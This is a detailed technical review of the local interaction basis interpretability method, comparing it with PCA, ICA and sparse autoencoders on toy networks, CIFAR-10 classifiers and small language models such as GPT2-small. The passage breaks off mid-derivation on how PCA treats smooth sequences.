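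which reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is correct. For any given $c$, the factors $\cos\omega_k c$ and $\sin\omega_k c$ are constants, so this last step is linear.

A single frequency barely separates the correct answer from nearby ones. With $k = 1$, the correct answer scores 1 and an answer that is off by one scores 0.998. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the remedy as doing the same addition on several circles that turn at different speeds. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and an answer that is off by one scores about −2.

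Nanda and colleagues confirmed this account by editing the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss sharply, while keeping only those five lowered it by 70 per cent. They also found ten directions in the 512-dimensional space of MLP neurons, a cosine and a sine for each frequency, that accounted for nearly all of the network's performance. Keeping only these directions halved the loss, and deleting them made the network perform worse than a uniform guess over the 113 answers.

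Researchers have since disagreed about what happens in the middle of the network. Some had held that certain transformers already add the angles in the attention layer (the "clock"), while others add the two points on the circle as vectors (the "pizza"). Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, conclude that both kinds add the points as vectors, and that the clock doesn't arise in practice. The sum of two points on a circle lies at an angle halfway between theirs, at a distance from the centre that depends on $x - y$, and the MLP has to do the remaining computation. Both accounts describe the network in terms of a few frequencies, so it makes sense to label features by frequency whichever is right.

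As part of their evidence, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues sorted the neurons by frequency and ran PCA on those that shared one. The first two principal components explained more than 99 per cent of the variance, and the inputs formed a disc when plotted along them. The researchers could sort the neurons because they knew what to look for, whereas LIB had to separate the frequencies without that knowledge. There was some reason to think Jacobians would help. Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, found that a close relative of LIB's pooled Jacobian matrix develops the repeating structure needed for the Fourier algorithm, even in a learning method that uses no neural network.

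### Labelling a direction by its frequencies

Every activation at the equals sign depends only on $x$ and $y$. We can therefore tabulate it for all 12,769 inputs and use a Fourier transform to write it as a sum of waves,

$$\cos\!\left(2\pi\,\frac{k_x x + k_y y + \phi}{113}\right),$$

each with its own frequencies $k_x$ and $k_y$ and its own shift $\phi$. Over the full set of inputs, different waves are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of the activation. A label such as "70% cos(7x+7y) + 30% cos(31x+31y)" gives each wave's share.

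The labels omit the shift, so two directions can have the same label without being duplicates. Bushnaq and colleagues expected up to two pure directions for each frequency, like the cosine and sine above. When the waves for $x+y$ and $x-y$ are equally strong, they combine into a product such as $\cos(kx)\cos(ky)$, and the researchers wrote the product if it gave a shorter label.

### Directions with variance but no effect

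The two bases differed most clearly in how many irrelevant directions they contained. In all five seeds, PCA had many directions just before the output weights that had no connection to the output, and LIB did not. Bushnaq and colleagues consider this failure of PCA rather trivial. PCA does not take into account the weights that come next, and running it after them instead of before would avoid the problem.

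The middle layer, between attention and the MLP, is a better test because it has no such easy fix. Bushnaq and colleagues inspected the interaction graphs by hand, covering the first 25 directions of each basis in each seed. They counted a direction as apparently irrelevant if it had incoming edges but no outgoing ones. They report 14 such directions for PCA and 3 for LIB, although the PCA directions they list individually come to 15. Out of 125 directions per basis, that is about 12 per cent for PCA and 2 per cent for LIB.

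The count is rough, and Bushnaq and colleagues expected some false positives. Of the 15 PCA directions listed, 6 come from seed 4 and only one from seed 3. The highest-ranked of them in any seed is only the 15th principal component.

LIB ranks directions by their effect on the next layer and drops those with none, so it was bound to do well here if the calculation worked at all. The PCA count is more informative. It suggests that the residual stream of a trained network contains leftover information, with enough variance for PCA to rank it in the top 25 but no visible use in later layers. The Jacobian step was designed for this situation.

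### Directions with a single frequency

Relevant directions may not be easy to name. In this network, the closest thing to a nameable direction is one that follows a single wave. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore took the ten leading directions in each of three layers and counted how many had more than 90 per cent of their variance in one Fourier term.

| Basis (30 directions per seed) | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 | Total (out of 150) |
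|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIB | 14 | 13 | 18 | 16 | 13 | 74 |
| PCA | 16 | 13 | 18 | 16 | 5 | 68 |

LIB has more single-wave directions in total only because of seed 4. In the other four seeds, PCA has 63 and LIB has 61. Seed 4 alone also produced LIB's apparent advantage in the embedding layer when Bushnaq and colleagues averaged over seeds. They concluded that LIB features are not clearly more monosemantic than PCA features.

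They don't explain the result for seed 4. Two or more frequencies may have had almost the same variance, in which case PCA can't separate them and returns arbitrary mixtures. A Jacobian step could separate them if the next layer responds to them with different strengths. If so, LIB has a real but occasional advantage, and five seeds are too few to estimate how often it occurs.

Roughly half of the leading directions in either basis failed the test, but a direction can fail even if it uses only one frequency, because the test measures how much of the direction's variance a single wave explains. For example, $\cos(kx) + \cos(ky)$ consists of two waves with half the variance each, so it scores only 50 per cent. If Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right, we should find directions like this in the middle of the network.

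Nanda and colleagues used a more lenient test on individual neurons, allowing any combination of waves up to second order at one frequency. Such combinations explained over 85 per cent of the variance in 433 of the 512 neurons, so the neurons of such a network are already fairly well sorted by frequency without any change of basis. Bushnaq and colleagues also expected pure frequencies mainly before the attention layer, because mixed frequencies there would produce useless cross-terms when the network multiplies the inputs together. Later layers can mix frequencies harmlessly. These points don't favour either basis, but they make the absolute numbers a poor measure of how understandable the directions are.

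### Edges and modules

In the edge-ablation test, the networks had to keep 99.9 per cent accuracy on the test sums. LIB needed fewer edges than PCA across the attention layer in all five seeds. Across the MLP layer, it needed fewer in three seeds and more in two. Other accuracy thresholds gave similar results.

If the two bases were equally good, LIB would beat PCA on all five seeds by chance about 3 per cent of the time. The attention result is therefore moderately good evidence that LIB is better, and Bushnaq and colleagues call it tentative. The MLP result is no evidence either way. In a related test that removed whole directions instead of edges, LIB usually needed slightly fewer directions than PCA, but the result depended heavily on the seed.

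The graphs can be very sparse. In seed 0, LIB needed 133 edges across attention, under 1 per cent of the more than 16,000 possible between two layers of width 128. A graph of that size is small enough to draw and read.

Bushnaq and colleagues then searched the graphs for modules. Ideally, each frequency would have its own module, since the different circles interact little until the output adds up their scores. Seed 0 came close to this. Its modules mostly separated the three most important frequencies, 49, 38 and 36, and one could follow each through the network.

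Both the paper and Apollo Research's announcement use this graph to illustrate the method, and both call it cherry-picked. It comes from the simplest of the five models. Bushnaq and colleagues also tuned the search for it by halving the resolution, a setting that controls how finely the algorithm divides the graph. The modules in the other seeds were less clear-cut, and the researchers concluded that the search did not work reliably. This is disappointing for a task with such an obvious modular structure. It doesn't count directly against the basis, though, because the search algorithm could be the cause, since it uses only a proxy for the kind of modularity in the theory.

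### A weak image classifier

The second test used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in all. Bushnaq and colleagues again trained five networks, this time plain MLPs with two hidden layers of 60 ReLU neurons. Their accuracy ranged from 46.6 to 48.4 per cent, while random guessing would give 10 per cent.

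That is weak for this dataset. Logistic regression on the raw pixels, which has no hidden layers, gets 41 per cent. Lin, Memisevic and Konda (2015), in *How far can we go without convolution*, reached about 70 per cent with fully connected networks, using bottleneck layers and an extra stage of pre-training. Bushnaq and colleagues expected their networks to rely on simple cues such as hue and brightness, so LIB is unlikely to find sophisticated visual concepts in them.

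Here LIB needed fewer edges than PCA between every pair of adjacent layers in every seed. The ablation test allowed accuracy to fall by at most 0.1 percentage points, and about 25 edges per pair were enough to stay within that limit. This is again under 1 per cent of the 3,600 possible edges between two layers of 60 neurons.

However, the test is less demanding for these networks than for the ones that add numbers. A network that must stay 99.9 per cent accurate has to keep giving almost exactly the same answers, whereas one that is wrong on more than half of its images can change many of its answers, including which mistakes it makes, without changing its accuracy. So although the 25 edges preserve accuracy, they may not preserve everything the network does. The same is true of PCA, so this doesn't undermine the comparison.

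### The animal and vehicle direction

In the LIB graph for the image classifier, one path of thick edges runs from the input to the output. Bushnaq and colleagues found that all the directions along it help to tell animals from vehicles. They describe the dataset as having five classes of each, but Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* lists six animals (bird, cat, deer, dog, frog and horse) and four vehicles (airplane, automobile, ship and truck). Someone who always answered "animal" would therefore be right 60 per cent of the time.

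The network itself is much better than that. If we add up its output probabilities within each group, the correct group has the higher total for 88.2 per cent of images. Its AUROC is 0.946, meaning that a randomly chosen animal gets a higher animal score than a randomly chosen vehicle 94.6 per cent of the time. The single LIB direction in the final layer has an AUROC of 0.932 when used alone as a classifier. LIB found one such direction in each layer, even in the raw pixels, whereas the PCA basis spread the same distinction over several directions.

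This is the best example in either experiment of a Jacobian step finding a feature that a person can name and that PCA had spread across several components. PCA still contributes, because LIB starts from the principal components of the output and uses the Jacobians to trace them back. The difference between animals and vehicles presumably accounts for much of the variation in the outputs but only a modest part of the variation in the pixels, so PCA on the pixels wouldn't necessarily isolate it.

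Bushnaq and colleagues ran two checks on their interpretation of the direction. The first gave it weak support, because the animal or vehicle label explained only 54 per cent of the variance along the direction. The other 46 per cent could be noise, or the direction could also represent something else.

To find out which, they replaced each image's activation along this direction with the average over all images in its group (animals or vehicles). Accuracy on the ten classes rose from 47.6 to 54.6 per cent.

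The intervention improves the network's accuracy because it uses the true label, which gives the network part of the answer. The original network got the group right for 88.2 per cent of images and the exact class right for 47.6 per cent. When it got the class right, it almost always got the group right too, so its class accuracy among correctly grouped images was about 54 per cent ($47.6/88.2$). If it did equally well on the remaining images once given their group, its overall accuracy would also be about 54 per cent, which is very close to the observed figure.

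The rise in accuracy is good evidence that later layers use the direction to distinguish animals from vehicles, since correcting a direction they didn't use would have changed nothing. The result also suggests that the unexplained 46 per cent of variance was mostly noise. The intervention left the direction with only two values, which removed any other information it carried, yet accuracy rose by about as much as we would expect from perfect information about the group. The estimate is too rough to rule out a minor second function.

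The experiment is weaker as evidence for LIB over PCA. Animals and vehicles differ on average along several principal components, and correcting any such direction in the same way would leak some of the label. Bushnaq and colleagues don't report correcting the PCA directions or a direction fitted by an ordinary linear classifier. Without these controls, we know that this direction matters, but not that correcting it helps more than correcting the alternatives. The comparison with PCA therefore depends on the AUROC scores, which show the distinction concentrated in one LIB direction across all five seeds.

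### How far the success goes

Apollo Research wrote in its announcement that, on toy models, the method finds a basis that is more sparsely interacting and "contains only computationally-relevant features". "Only" is too strong, because three LIB directions in the middle layer appear irrelevant, but the method does improve on PCA. The sparsity claim holds throughout the image classifiers. In the modular addition networks, it holds across attention but not across the MLP.

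The paper's results section describes LIB and PCA features as about equally interpretable, but its conclusion says that LIB gives more interpretable representations on the toy models. The single-frequency counts support the first statement. The animal and vehicle direction supports the second, but it is only one feature in one weak classifier. Seed 4 may also support the second.

LIB did best on relevance, the property it selects for most directly, and improved sparsity only partially. Bushnaq and colleagues had hoped that directions with these two properties would also be interpretable. On modular addition, where they could check this against a known algorithm, LIB had no consistent advantage over PCA. Saying that LIB works on toy models therefore overstates its success and exaggerates the contrast with language models.

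## What happened on GPT2-small and TinyStories-1M?

Nobody has a list of the features that a language model uses, so Bushnaq and colleagues could not check LIB against a known algorithm as they had with modular addition. They counted edges as before, but had to judge the directions by reading the text that activated them. A few directions tracked a token's position in the text, but the researchers could make little sense of the others in either basis. LIB's interaction graphs were not much sparser than PCA's.

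### The models and the data

Both are pretrained models that follow the GPT-2 design, including layer norm. TinyStories-1M is a very small model trained on short, simple stories.

| | GPT2-small | TinyStories-1M |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 85 million | 1 million |
| Layers | 12 | 8 |
| Width of the residual stream | 768 | 64 |
| Text | OpenWebText (web pages) | TinyStories |
| Data for PCA | 50,000 sequences (51 million tokens) | 99 per cent of the dataset |
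| Data for the Jacobians | 500 sequences (512,000 tokens) | 50,000 sequences (10 million tokens) |

For GPT2-small, the Jacobian step used a hundredth of the data that PCA used, because it takes far more compute per sequence. PCA needs only the activations from one forward pass, whereas the Jacobian step needs a backward pass for every feature in the next layer. LIB's random projection removes the need for a separate pass for each position, but not for each feature. With 768 features in the next layer, 500 sequences take 384,000 backward passes for each layer. The whole step took about 24 GPU-hours on A100 data-centre GPUs.

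TinyStories-1M needs much less compute than GPT2-small, so its Jacobians could cover about 20 times as many tokens. This makes the two models harder to compare, because the number of tokens differs as well as the model size.

### Directions that track position

The first four LIB directions in GPT2-small clearly track a token's position in the sequence. Bushnaq and colleagues plotted the value along each direction against position, using the sixth block as their example, and found that position explained about 97 per cent of the variance in these four directions.

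The first direction separates the first token from the others. The second changes in proportion to the token's position. The third and fourth rise and fall in waves along the sequence. Because these waves are out of step, together they trace a circle, which the steady change along the second direction stretches into a helix. These directions account for the helix that researchers had already noticed in GPT2-small. The plots looked similar in most layers of the model.

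The positional interpretation is the best supported in the language-model experiments, because it predicts the value along each direction over its whole range. But the PCA basis also contains positional directions, so the finding is not evidence for the Jacobian step. Position is also unusually easy to find. Every token has one, so a positional feature is always active, which makes it easier for the feature to have its own axis.

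### Directions that respond to words

For the remaining directions, Bushnaq and colleagues displayed the passages that gave each direction its highest and lowest values, along with passages from four intervals in between. They looked at both ends because values along a LIB direction can be negative, unlike feature activations in a standard sparse autoencoder.

Direction 105, at the start of the sixth block, was one of the more interpretable directions. Its values are highest on the first token of surnames and brand names, as in "Ted Nugent", "Greg Nicotero" and "Tupperware". Two passages from an intermediate interval of values also fit this pattern ("John C. Wright" and "Bruce Coddle"), but other passages do not. The researchers considered the direction only somewhat interpretable.

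Direction 109 shows how top examples can mislead. Most of its highest values fall on the word "Hawk" in the name of one graphics card, and others fall on surnames beginning with H. Its lowest values fall mostly on "cos" and similar tokens. Neither "names beginning with H", the label that the top examples might suggest, nor any other label suggested by the extremes explains the passages in the middle intervals, so Bushnaq and colleagues concluded that an interpretation based on the top examples was probably wrong.

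The middle of the range matters because a direction in a PCA or LIB basis has some non-zero value on almost every token. If the values follow a bell curve, tokens more than three standard deviations from the mean account for only about 3 per cent of the variance, and a short list of top examples accounts for even less. One web page that keeps repeating the name of a graphics card could fill such a list. Bushnaq and colleagues suggested looking at more passages with intermediate values and writing new prompts to test a proposed label, but left both for future work.

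Three more directions, picked at random from the same block, were no easier to interpret. Direction 304 has its lowest values on tokens related to watching, but this doesn't explain its middle or highest values. Directions 82 and 477 have no clear meaning. These five directions are a small sample of several hundred, and all rank well below the top, so they are poor evidence about the directions that come right after the positional ones. The researchers also put a random selection from every layer online and describe the other blocks as qualitatively similar.

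The LIB directions looked much the same as the PCA directions and were not noticeably easier to name, though they should have been if the Jacobian step had uncovered the model's features. This comparison matters more than the handful of individual examples.

### The interaction graph

Bushnaq and colleagues also drew the interaction graph for one block in the middle of GPT2-small, showing the first 50 directions in each layer. The graph has six sets of edges: one for attention, one for the MLP, and four for the block's two layer norms, which have two steps each.

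The layer-norm edges are mostly one to one, as intended. The exception is the extra feature that stores the variance. Every direction affects this feature, and it necessarily affects every output. The direction for the first position has the strongest influence on it, because GPT-2 gives the first token an activation with an unusually large norm.

Across attention, the directions for the first position and for the position count connect strongly to most of the outputs. This is also unsurprising, because attention often depends on where tokens are. Both patterns help confirm that the method picks up real influences, though the researchers learned nothing new about GPT-2 from them. They couldn't make much sense of the rest of the graph, because the edges across the attention and MLP layers were too dense to interpret by inspection.

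### How many edges the models need

For the language models, the edge-ablation test allowed the loss to rise by at most 0.1. The loss is cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct next token. A rise of 0.1 means the geometric mean of this probability falls by about 10 per cent.

In GPT2-small, Bushnaq and colleagues could remove 80 to 95 per cent of the edges in either basis. That still leaves between 29,000 and 118,000 edges between two adjacent layers, because layers with 768 directions each have about 590,000 possible edges between them. Each output direction therefore still has between 38 and 154 inputs on average. The small image classifiers needed about 25 edges between two layers of 60 neurons, fewer than one for every two outputs. The tests used different tolerances, so the comparison is rough, but the GPT2-small graph has too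 many edges for anyone to read it as they could read the image classifier's graph.

The figures may also understate how many edges the language models need, since the test prunes one layer at a time. Pruning all 24 attention and MLP layers of GPT2-small together would probably raise the loss by much more than 0.1, so a graph of the whole model at that level of accuracy would need even more edges per layer.

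In GPT2-small, LIB needed slightly fewer edges than PCA in some early attention layers and most MLP layers, but the results were noisy. In TinyStories-1M, LIB was sparser than PCA in every attention and MLP layer. Results for the layer-norm steps were mixed and differed greatly between the two models, but these steps are very sparse in both bases and matter less.

LIB may have done better on TinyStories-1M because the model is smaller or because the larger dataset produced a better basis. Bushnaq and colleagues did not rerun GPT2-small with more data to find out, because they reasoned that the graph would still be too dense for their purposes even if LIB could remove about 90 per cent of the edges instead of about 80. Their decision seems reasonable, since a layer of width 768 would still have about 59,000 edges, down from about 118,000.

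The language models' graphs showed no evidence of modules either. This is weak evidence that the models have no modules, because the same search method had been unreliable even on modular addition, and a dense graph makes the search harder.

### Some layers, most layers or none

Bushnaq and colleagues describe the sparsity result in several ways. In the paper's list of findings, they write that LIB is sparser than PCA in "most layers" of the language models. In the conclusion they write "some layers", and in the abstract they deny any substantial improvement. They are blunter in their announcement on Apollo Research's website, where they write that sparsity increases "only slightly (for Tinystories-1M) or not at all (GPT2-small)" and call the work "mostly a negative result".

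These descriptions are compatible if LIB saves a few edges in most layers but the savings are within the noise. One can then count the layers and call LIB sparser, or look at the size of the savings and call it no better. The size matters more to anyone deciding whether to use the method, so the announcement is the better guide to GPT2-small. For TinyStories-1M, "only slightly" may understate the gain. The hypothetical improvement from 80 to 90 per cent, which was meant to resemble that gain, would halve the number of edges left.

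The announcement is also too harsh when it says that LIB can identify no interpretable features in the language models, because it overlooks the four positional directions.

### Limits of the test

The researchers judged interpretability by eye. They report no automated scores and no blinded comparison, in which the judge would not know which basis a direction came from. Bias is unlikely to explain the result, because they had hoped LIB would do better. But they could easily have missed a modest difference between two bases that both look bad, though they are less likely to have missed a large one.

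Automated scoring like that used by Cunningham and colleagues was already available at the time. *Shaped SAEs* (Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow, 2026) uses a more recent variant to score features from sparse autoencoders. A language model reads 12 passages that strongly activate a feature and writes a one-line explanation. Using only that explanation, it then tries to separate 8 new passages that activate the feature from 8 that activate other features. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

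A test like this would have quantified the comparison between LIB and PCA, but it would not have solved the problem with direction 109. All the passages come from the top of a feature's range, so a label such as "names beginning with H" might well have passed. For directions that are active on almost every token, a correlation-based score is more suitable, provided the test passages include intermediate values.

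Another weakness is that Bushnaq and colleagues reported measurements for only one alternative to LIB, PCA. They write in a footnote that sparse autoencoder features were "subjectively" easier for people to interpret than LIB's. PCA is also a weak method to tie with. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, recent benchmarks found that PCA did worse than most other methods, including sparse autoencoders, at detecting concepts and at steering a model's behaviour.

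The sparsity test didn't include a random rotation of the axes as a baseline, so we can't tell how much of the 80 to 95 per cent is due to PCA and LIB. Most of those edges may be weak in any basis, in which case neither method has simplified the graph much.

Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that their limit of 0.1 on the rise in loss was arbitrary, and they call it a relatively large increase. A stricter limit would leave more edges in both bases and might widen or narrow the gap between them. Other thresholds gave similar results on modular addition, but they report no such check for the language models.

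Finally, the experiments cover only two language models, both tiny by current standards. The researchers trained five networks for each of the smaller tasks, so they could see how much the results varied between seeds, but they had only one copy of each language model. All the directions they discuss in detail come from GPT2-small, so the evidence on TinyStories-1M is mainly about sparsity.

### Later work on larger models

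As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of these experiments or a LIB basis for a larger model. The compute needed for Jacobians probably isn't the main reason. In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) computed exact layer-to-layer Jacobians on 1,000 samples of text for three much larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B, which has nearly a hundred times as many parameters as GPT2-small. They studied how disturbances spread through the layers, not what individual directions mean.

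Fernando and Guitchounts also applied the Leiden algorithm, which LIB uses to find modules, to correlations between the residual stream's original coordinates. They found between 6 and 87 groups per layer, and these groups explained more of the variance in the Jacobians than random groups of the same sizes did. However, the same was true in all 32 layers of an untrained copy of OLMo 3 7B, another of the three models. So if someone repeats the module search on a language model and finds modules, part of that structure may come from the architecture, and only a comparison with an untrained copy can separate that part from what the model learned.

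Noroozi and colleagues ran the study closest to LIB, using Gemma-2-2B and GPT-2 Small. They averaged the Jacobians from a middle layer to the final layer and projected activations onto the directions with the largest singular values (1,536 of 2,304 for Gemma-2-2B). They then trained simple classifiers, each limited to a few coordinates of the activation, on 36 tasks such as identifying the topic of a news story. The projection improved the classifiers at both layers tested. On a broader set of 113 tasks, it made little difference at one layer and helped slightly at the other.

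These results support one part of LIB, removing directions that have little effect on later layers. They don't test the other part, using the singular vectors as axes, because Noroozi and colleagues project the activations but leave them in their original coordinates. Their ranking of directions also differs from LIB's, because they average the Jacobian itself while LIB averages squared effects. If a direction raises an output in half of all contexts and lowers it by the same amount in the other half, its effects cancel in the averaged Jacobian but not in LIB's average, so only LIB would rank it as important.

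The LIB team suspected that language models have more features than dimensions, and hoped to extend the method to overcomplete sets of directions. A later paper by LIB's lead author, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), doesn't require a basis and decomposes a model's weights instead of its activations. It splits each weight matrix of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into a sum of simple pieces, and allows more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns.

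## Are principal components of language model activations interpretable?

LIB did little better than PCA on language models. How poor that result is depends on how interpretable PCA's components are, which varies with the activations used. When researchers run PCA on activations from ordinary text, the leading components often have recognisable meanings, but most of the others do not. The first component often captures the relevant difference if the activations are chosen to differ in one respect, such as the character a model is playing.

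### Ordinary text

The 2023 post *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, a forerunner of the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, applied the same automated test to an MLP layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model. The test scores a direction by how well a written description predicts its activations. About the first 30 of the 2,048 principal components were highly interpretable, but the rest were no more interpretable than single neurons.

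PCA's average score therefore depends heavily on which components it includes. The post's comparison used 40 to 150 directions per method and took the top components for PCA, which should have raised PCA's score. PCA still did not score higher than the neurons overall.

Cunningham and colleagues then tested 150 directions per method in the residual stream. In the early layers, SAE features scored far higher than principal components, random directions or the original coordinates, but this lead shrank with depth. By layer 4, the second-to-last layer, independent component analysis (ICA, explained below) did about as well as the SAE, and in the final layer the SAE had almost no advantage over any method. The SAE's scores were also modest. Its first five features in layer 1 scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19, where 1 would be a perfect prediction.

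SAEs with fewer directions than the activation space has dimensions scored about as well as larger SAEs, although they reconstructed the activations less accurately. This suggests that SAEs' lead over PCA does not come simply from having more directions.

The scoring usually mixes passages that strongly activate a direction with random ones. If a direction's activation is high throughout one passage and low throughout another, a description like "numeric values, sequences, and lists" can score well without explaining any variation within either passage. This flaw matters for directions with non-zero values on almost every token, as in PCA. In one residual-stream test in the 2023 post, the original coordinates scored as well as the sparse features on the mixed passages, but worse when the strongly activating and random passages were scored separately.

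Cunningham and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't rely on descriptions. They gave Pythia-410M sentences such as "Alice gave a snack to", where the context determines which name comes next, and variants that called for a different name. They then copied selected feature values from the variant into the original run and measured how closely the model's predictions matched those for the variant. Reaching a given match took more and larger edits with principal components than with SAE features, so PCA had spread the relevant information over more directions.

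Among the SAE features, the correlation between variance and interpretability score was only 0.02. Skew and kurtosis, two measures of the shape of a feature's distribution, had correlations of about 0.2 with the score. Skew measures lopsidedness, and kurtosis is high when much of the variance comes from rare, extreme values.

### Choosing axes by the shape of the distribution

PCA uses only variances and covariances, so it can't use the shape of the activations' distribution. Whitening leaves the choice of rotation open. LIB chooses the rotation using Jacobians, whereas ICA chooses the one that makes the values along each axis look least like a bell curve.

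Bell curves are worth avoiding because mixing features produces them. A feature that equals 1 on 1 per cent of tokens and 0 on the rest has an excess kurtosis of about 95, compared with zero for a bell curve. For the sum of 100 such independent features, it is about 0.95. A direction with high kurtosis is therefore more likely to follow one rare feature than a mixture of many.

In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) applied ICA to GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B, using a million activations per layer. They drew 50 components at random from each model and labelled the side of each component, positive or negative, that had the strongest example. For each label, an annotator wrote prompts that should activate the component and similar prompts that should not. For instance, a component labelled as gaming language scored 21.5 on advice not to fight before the dragon appears, and 0.2 on a matching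 sentence about not leaving before dinner.

The annotators gave high-confidence labels to 127 of the 150 components, including 44 of the 50 from GPT-2 Small. A second expert tested the 127 labels with new prompts, fully supporting 121 and partly supporting the other 6.

Like LIB, ICA returns at most as many directions as the space has dimensions, and Bushnaq and colleagues could name few LIB directions in the same model, GPT-2 Small. The two inspections are not strictly comparable, because Liu and Han labelled only one side of each component, looked at middle values mainly when the pattern was unclear, and didn't include LIB or PCA directions in the audit. But the contrast is large enough to suggest that a set of directions this small can contain many nameable ones, even in GPT-2 Small, and that whitening was not the reason LIB's directions were hard to read.

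Liu and Han compared ICA with PCA on SAEBench, a benchmark designed for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). For each of eight text-classification datasets, the benchmark ranks a method's coordinates by how well they separate the classes, then trains a simple classifier on only the top few. ICA consistently beat PCA in all three models and was competitive with publicly available SAEs. ICA and PCA start from the same variances and covariances, so ICA's advantage presumably comes from its choice of axes.

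Some of ICA's advantage in the labelling may come from picking patterns that are easy to see. Liu and Han measured how much preceding text a component needs before it activates, and found that components with higher kurtosis needed less (correlations between −0.41 and −0.50). A component that responds to one word is easier to label than one that depends on a paragraph, but it isn't necessarily more important to the model.

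ICA is also harder to fit than PCA. On the raw activations of GPT-2 Small, ICA met the standard stopping rule in only 2 of 12 layers. Liu and Han raised this to 10 by scaling every activation to the same length and accepting a fit once 95 per cent of its components had converged. Earlier comparisons, including Cunningham and colleagues', used a standard implementation, so their results may understate how well ICA works.

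### Different axes for different regions

PCA and ICA both use one set of axes for the whole activation space. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, instead divide the space into as many as 32,000 regions, each with a centre $\mu_k$ and ten axes of its own, the columns of $W_k$. An activation in region $k$ is then roughly

$$x \approx \mu_k + W_k z ,$$

where $z$ gives its position within the region. In Llama 3.1 8B, one region covers genres of fiction. Adding one of its axes to an activation promotes words like "fantasy" and "adventure", another promotes "sitcom" and "television", and a third promotes "detective" and "spy". A different region centres on the word "National", and its axes separate sports leagues, committees and historic registers. A single set of global axes would have to serve both regions.

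Shafran and colleagues compared methods on a benchmark that tests whether a method can locate variables the model uses. The four variables are an entity's continent, language and country, and the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question. For PCA, SAEs and local regions, a procedure trained on labelled examples selects which of the method's directions to intervene on. The score is the percentage of cases in which the intervention changes the model's behaviour as it should. DAS, a supervised method that learns its directions from the labels, shows roughly what score is achievable.

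| Model | Variable | PCA | SAE | Local regions | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 84.2 |
| | Language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 69.7 |
| | Country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 67.7 |
| | Answer position | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 92.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 81.1 |
| | Language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 69.1 |
| | Country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 64.1 |
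| | Answer position | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 91.7 |

PCA beats the SAE in four of the eight comparisons, and on answer position it wins by 9 to 13 points. The local regions beat PCA in seven of the eight, by 7 to 16 points on facts about entities. Shafran and colleagues fitted the regions to the benchmark's own training examples for this test, so the gap might differ for regions fitted to ordinary text.

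These scores are better than we would expect from the interpretability tests, probably because the benchmark can use several components together. If five principal components jointly encode the answer position, intervening on all five works even if none of them is interpretable alone. PCA can therefore score well by finding the right subspace, even if it doesn't find the right axes within it.

The axes within a region have the same problem. For any rotation $Q$, $W_k$ and $W_k Q$ give the same covariances, because $(W_kQ)(W_kQ)^\top = W_kW_k^\top$. Shafran and colleagues therefore treat the subspace as the meaningful object when they interpret an individual activation. Even so, when they asked people and a language model to label the two ends of individual axes, the labellers rarely answered "no pattern". But the labellers saw only the 12 most extreme passages at each end, and extreme passages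 can be misleading, as they were for GPT2-small's direction 109.

### How variance can mislead

A few very large activations can dominate the leading components. Suppose that one token in a thousand is displaced along some direction by 100 times the standard deviation of an ordinary direction. This adds about $0.001 \times 100^2 = 10$ times the variance of an ordinary direction, so PCA ranks the direction above ordinary ones even though it carries almost no information about the other 999 tokens. Transformers do produce such outliers, for example at GPT-2's first token, which makes up about a thousandth of the data in sequences of 1,024 tokens. Rescaling the activations to equal length, as Liu and Han did, reduces the problem but discards any information carried by the length.

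Another difficulty, and a possible explanation for seed 4 in the modular addition experiment, is that PCA can't tell apart features with equal variances. Near-equality is almost as bad. Let two features on perpendicular axes have variances of 1.00 and 1.01 and a covariance of 0.01, which is a correlation of only about 1 per cent. The angle $\theta$ between the features' axes and the principal components satisfies

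$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{2 \times 0.01}{1.01 - 1.00} = 2 ,$$

so $\theta$ is about 32 degrees. Each component is then a mixture of both features, with squared weights of about 72 and 28 per cent.

Gaps of this size are plausible in a language model. If variance fell by a factor of 1,000 across 768 components, at a constant percentage rate, each component would have about 0.9 per cent less variance than the one before it. The gaps tend to be wider among the highest-variance components, which may be one reason the first 30 components in Pythia-70M were interpretable and the later ones were not.

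PCA also forces its axes to be perpendicular, but real features need not be at right angles. Let one feature have variance 4 along $(1, 0)$, and let an independent feature have variance 2 along the diagonal $(1,1)/\sqrt2$. The covariance matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 5 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

and its first component lies 13 degrees from the first feature. The second component lies 58 degrees from the second feature. ICA and LIB are less restrictive, because axes that are perpendicular after whitening can be oblique in the original space. They still require the coordinates to be uncorrelated, which is unrealistic for features like "text about Spain" and "text about Madrid".

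Smooth sequences cause a stranger problem. Suppose that a quantity changes gradually along a sequence of positions, and that the covariance between positions $s$ and $t$ depends only on the distance between them, so we can write it as $c(s-t)$. To avoid special cases at the ends, join the sequence into a loop. For any wave that fits the loop a whole number of times,

$$\sum_t c(s-t)\cos(\omega t) = \Big(\sum_u c(u)\cos(\omega u)\Big)\cos(\omega s) .$$

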